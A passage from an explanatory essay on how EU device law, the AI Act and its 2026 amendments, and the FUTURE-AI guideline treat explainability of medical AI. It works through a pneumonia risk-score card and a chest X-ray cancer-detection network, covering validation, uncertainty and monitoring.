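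Most AI systems that diagnose patients or guide treatment are medical devices in EU law. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes by risk. Its Rule 11 closely resembles the guidelines' context sentence. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm.

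A higher class means stricter checks, but it does not require fuller explanations. From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess devices) must examine the product before sale. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and works as intended, give users instructions that cover its known risks, and keep monitoring it on the market. The MDR does not mention explainability, so a manufacturer can meet its requirements with a black box if the evidence is good enough. European lawmakers took much the same position on this in 2017 as Ghassemi and colleagues did in 2021.

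From August 2028, the AI Act adds duties on interpretable output and human oversight. *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that almost all AI-enabled devices count as high-risk because they need assessment by a notified body. Only some devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as certain class I products, can fall outside the category.

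In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national device authorities work together, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board (AIB) issued *MDCG 2025-6*, guidance on combining the two laws. It is a set of questions and answers, mainly for manufacturers, and is not legally binding. According to OpenRegulatory's summary, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), the AI Act does not change a device's class under the MDR, and manufacturers may handle both sets of requirements in one quality system and one technical file as long as they cover both in full.

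GMP Publishing's *EU Dual application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based medical devices* adds that the guidance deals with human oversight, transparency and explainability. It also distinguishes the AI Act's "deployer" from the MDR's "user". This affects who gets an explanation, because the deployer will often be the hospital, while the user is whoever operates the device, who may be a doctor or a patient with an app. A manual that satisfies the hospital's technical department may not help a doctor using the device.

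### The 2026 changes and the pending reform

Manufacturers had hoped to avoid the double set of rules, and industry associations lobbied for regulating medical AI through device law alone during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Parliament proposed moving the device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The final compromise left them in Section A.

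Instead, lawmakers let the Commission limit the Act's duties where product law protects people equally well (the new Article 2(13) on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page). Under a recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the level of protection must not fall. Risk management is an obvious candidate, since device law already regulates it in detail. The MDR has no requirement on interpreting a model's output, so it would be harder to argue that it gives equivalent protection there. As another simplification, the Commission must request technical standards that cover the AI Act and product law together, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

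A separate reform could still take medical AI out of most of the Act. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the medical device regulations (European Parliament, *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*, 2025) that would move them to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, according to *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026). The Commission would instead have to write AI requirements into device law, taking the Act's requirements "into account".

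How much would change is disputed. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the choice of section does not affect what developers have to fulfil, because the same requirements would have reappeared in device law. But that is a prediction about rules the Commission has not written, and the Commission could take a requirement into account without copying it. Device law has no equivalent of the duty to make output interpretable that would apply if that duty were left out.

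The proposal would also put some software in lower classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) points out that devices in a low enough class no longer need a notified body. As long as the regulations stay in Section A, a device that needs no outside assessment isn't high-risk under the AI Act either. A change to Rule 11 could therefore exempt an app from the Act's transparency duties without anyone amending those duties.

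The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, which suggests the move to Section B has survived so far. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned on the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning is consistent with the proposal's contents. Parliament and the governments in the Council still have to agree on a text.

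### The FUTURE-AI guideline

Medical consensus guidance is more direct about explanations. An international group of experts published the FUTURE-AI guideline in the *BMJ* in 2025. The name stands for its six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The guideline has no legal force.

The 2019 guidelines state that the degree of explicability needed depends on context, and FUTURE-AI gives developers a way to determine it. They should work out with a tool's intended users whether it needs explanations and what kind, then evaluate whether the explanations work. Under this approach, a heat map that doesn't help doctors notice a biased model is a defect in the product, even if it looks plausible. A developer could also conclude that a particular tool doesn't need to explain individual outputs, which the 2019 guidelines allow only implicitly.

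Asking users has a weakness. Doctors may ask for heat maps because they find them reassuring, so the evaluation matters more than the request.

### A risk score on a card

Two designs show what this would mean in practice. The first is a bedside score for deciding whether to admit a pneumonia patient to hospital. Doctors add one point each for confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older, and admit patients with two or more points. Doctors already use similar scores, and the methods in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) and *FasterRisk* (2022) can derive new ones from data. The second is a neural network that examines chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer.

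An error by either model can kill, so both need the highest degree of interpretability under the context sentence. Their other requirements differ, based on the guidelines' passages on black boxes, transparency and technical robustness. Under the robustness requirement, accuracy is especially important where lives are at stake, and a system that cannot avoid occasional errors should indicate how likely they are. The table lists what each design would need, though the details are inferences because the guidelines do not discuss either case.

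| | Score on a card | X-ray network |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The points for each patient, and why the cut-off is two | Purpose, error rates and known weaknesses, with suspicious areas marked for checking |
| Validation | Patients from other hospitals, a comparison with more complex models, and a review of each item by doctors | Other hospitals and scanners, results for each patient group, and a trial with radiologists using it |
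| Uncertainty | A range of death rates for each total | Probabilities that match actual outcomes, and a refusal to judge unusual images |
| Monitoring | Predicted against actual deaths, with a record of treatment | Flag rates for each scanner, later cancer diagnoses, and the version behind each output |

A doctor using the card can see how it produces a score. If a confused woman of 64 scores one point, the doctor can see that she would have been admitted at 65, and can admit her anyway. The doctor also knows what the score leaves out. No item on the card reflects asthma, for example, so the doctor can allow for a patient's asthma without worrying about counting it twice.

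A readable card can still give a false impression of precision. Suppose 900 patients in the original study had one point and 27 of them (3%) died. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the true rate is between about 2% and 4%. Only 40 patients had four points, and 12 died. The card might print "30%", but the data are compatible with anything from 18% to 45%. The range is easy to print, and doctors can use it to judge how far to rely on the number.

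Treatment makes the card harder to monitor. Once doctors admit everyone with two or more points and treat them well, fewer of those patients die, and the score seems to exaggerate their risk. If the hospital then recalculates the points from new records, it may reduce the weight of low blood pressure for the same reason that the pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. To avoid this, the hospital has to record how it treated each patient.

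The main objection to the card is that a more complex model may be more accurate. Suppose that, with the same number of admissions, the card identifies 80 of every 100 patients who would die at home and a neural network using 60 laboratory values identifies 88. Identifying those eight additional patients is the argument for choosing accuracy over explanation. A hospital should at least test an additive model with the same 60 values, which might identify most of the eight, and have doctors check its curves for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

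The law also applies unevenly. A score printed on a paper card isn't software, so Rule 11 does not cover it, and it may be too simple to count as an AI system under the AI Act. The reasons for validating it carefully are the same whichever law applies.

### An X-ray network that nobody can explain

No interpretable model is likely to do the X-ray network's job, so the hospital has to rely on traceability, audits and openness, which the guidelines offer as substitutes for an explanation.

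Openness starts with giving doctors figures they can use. Suppose the network finds 92% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of patients without cancer. In X-rays of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, it flags 92 of the cancers and misses eight. It also flags 990 patients who don't have cancer, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. A doctor who knows only that the network is "over 90% accurate" will alarm many patients who don't have cancer.

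A network can also work badly for one group of cases even when its average results are good. If it finds 36 of the 40 cancers in test X-rays from portable machines, its detection rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. The manufacturer should report that range, and a hospital that mainly uses portable machines should ask for more evidence before it buys.

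A mark on the image is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for an explanation. It shows the radiologist where to look, and she can then judge the shadow on the lung herself. In Jabbour's study, the clinicians had to infer from the map whether the model was sound, which is much harder. The mark doesn't help with the eight missed cancers, because those images have no mark.

How the hospital uses the network therefore matters more than the picture that comes with it. If a radiologist reads every X-ray and the network only adds flags, a cancer the network misses does harm only if the radiologist misses it too, perhaps because relying on the network has made her careless. She can also explain every finding in her own words. If the network clears images that nobody then reads, the hospital saves far more time, but no one can explain why an image was cleared. This second use needs much stronger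 validation, ideally a trial that follows patients until missed cancers would have appeared.

Monitoring should also concentrate on missed cancers. With eight missed cancers among 8,918 cleared X-rays, a random sample of 500 would contain fewer than one on average, so a radiologist who reread the sample and found none would have learned little. The hospital would learn more by checking whether cleared patients are later diagnosed with cancer, but this takes years. In the meantime, it can watch for sudden changes, such as a doubling in the share of flagged images after a new scanner is introduced. It also needs to know which version of the network produced each result, which *Explainable AI in Healthcare* treats as a matter of accountability.

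If the network flags a patient, the radiologist explains the result to her, with the help of a biopsy if necessary. A patient it clears has no decision to contest and no reason to suspect one, so the most useful thing the hospital can tell him is that the test misses about eight in every hundred cancers and that he should come back if his cough hasn't gone in three weeks.
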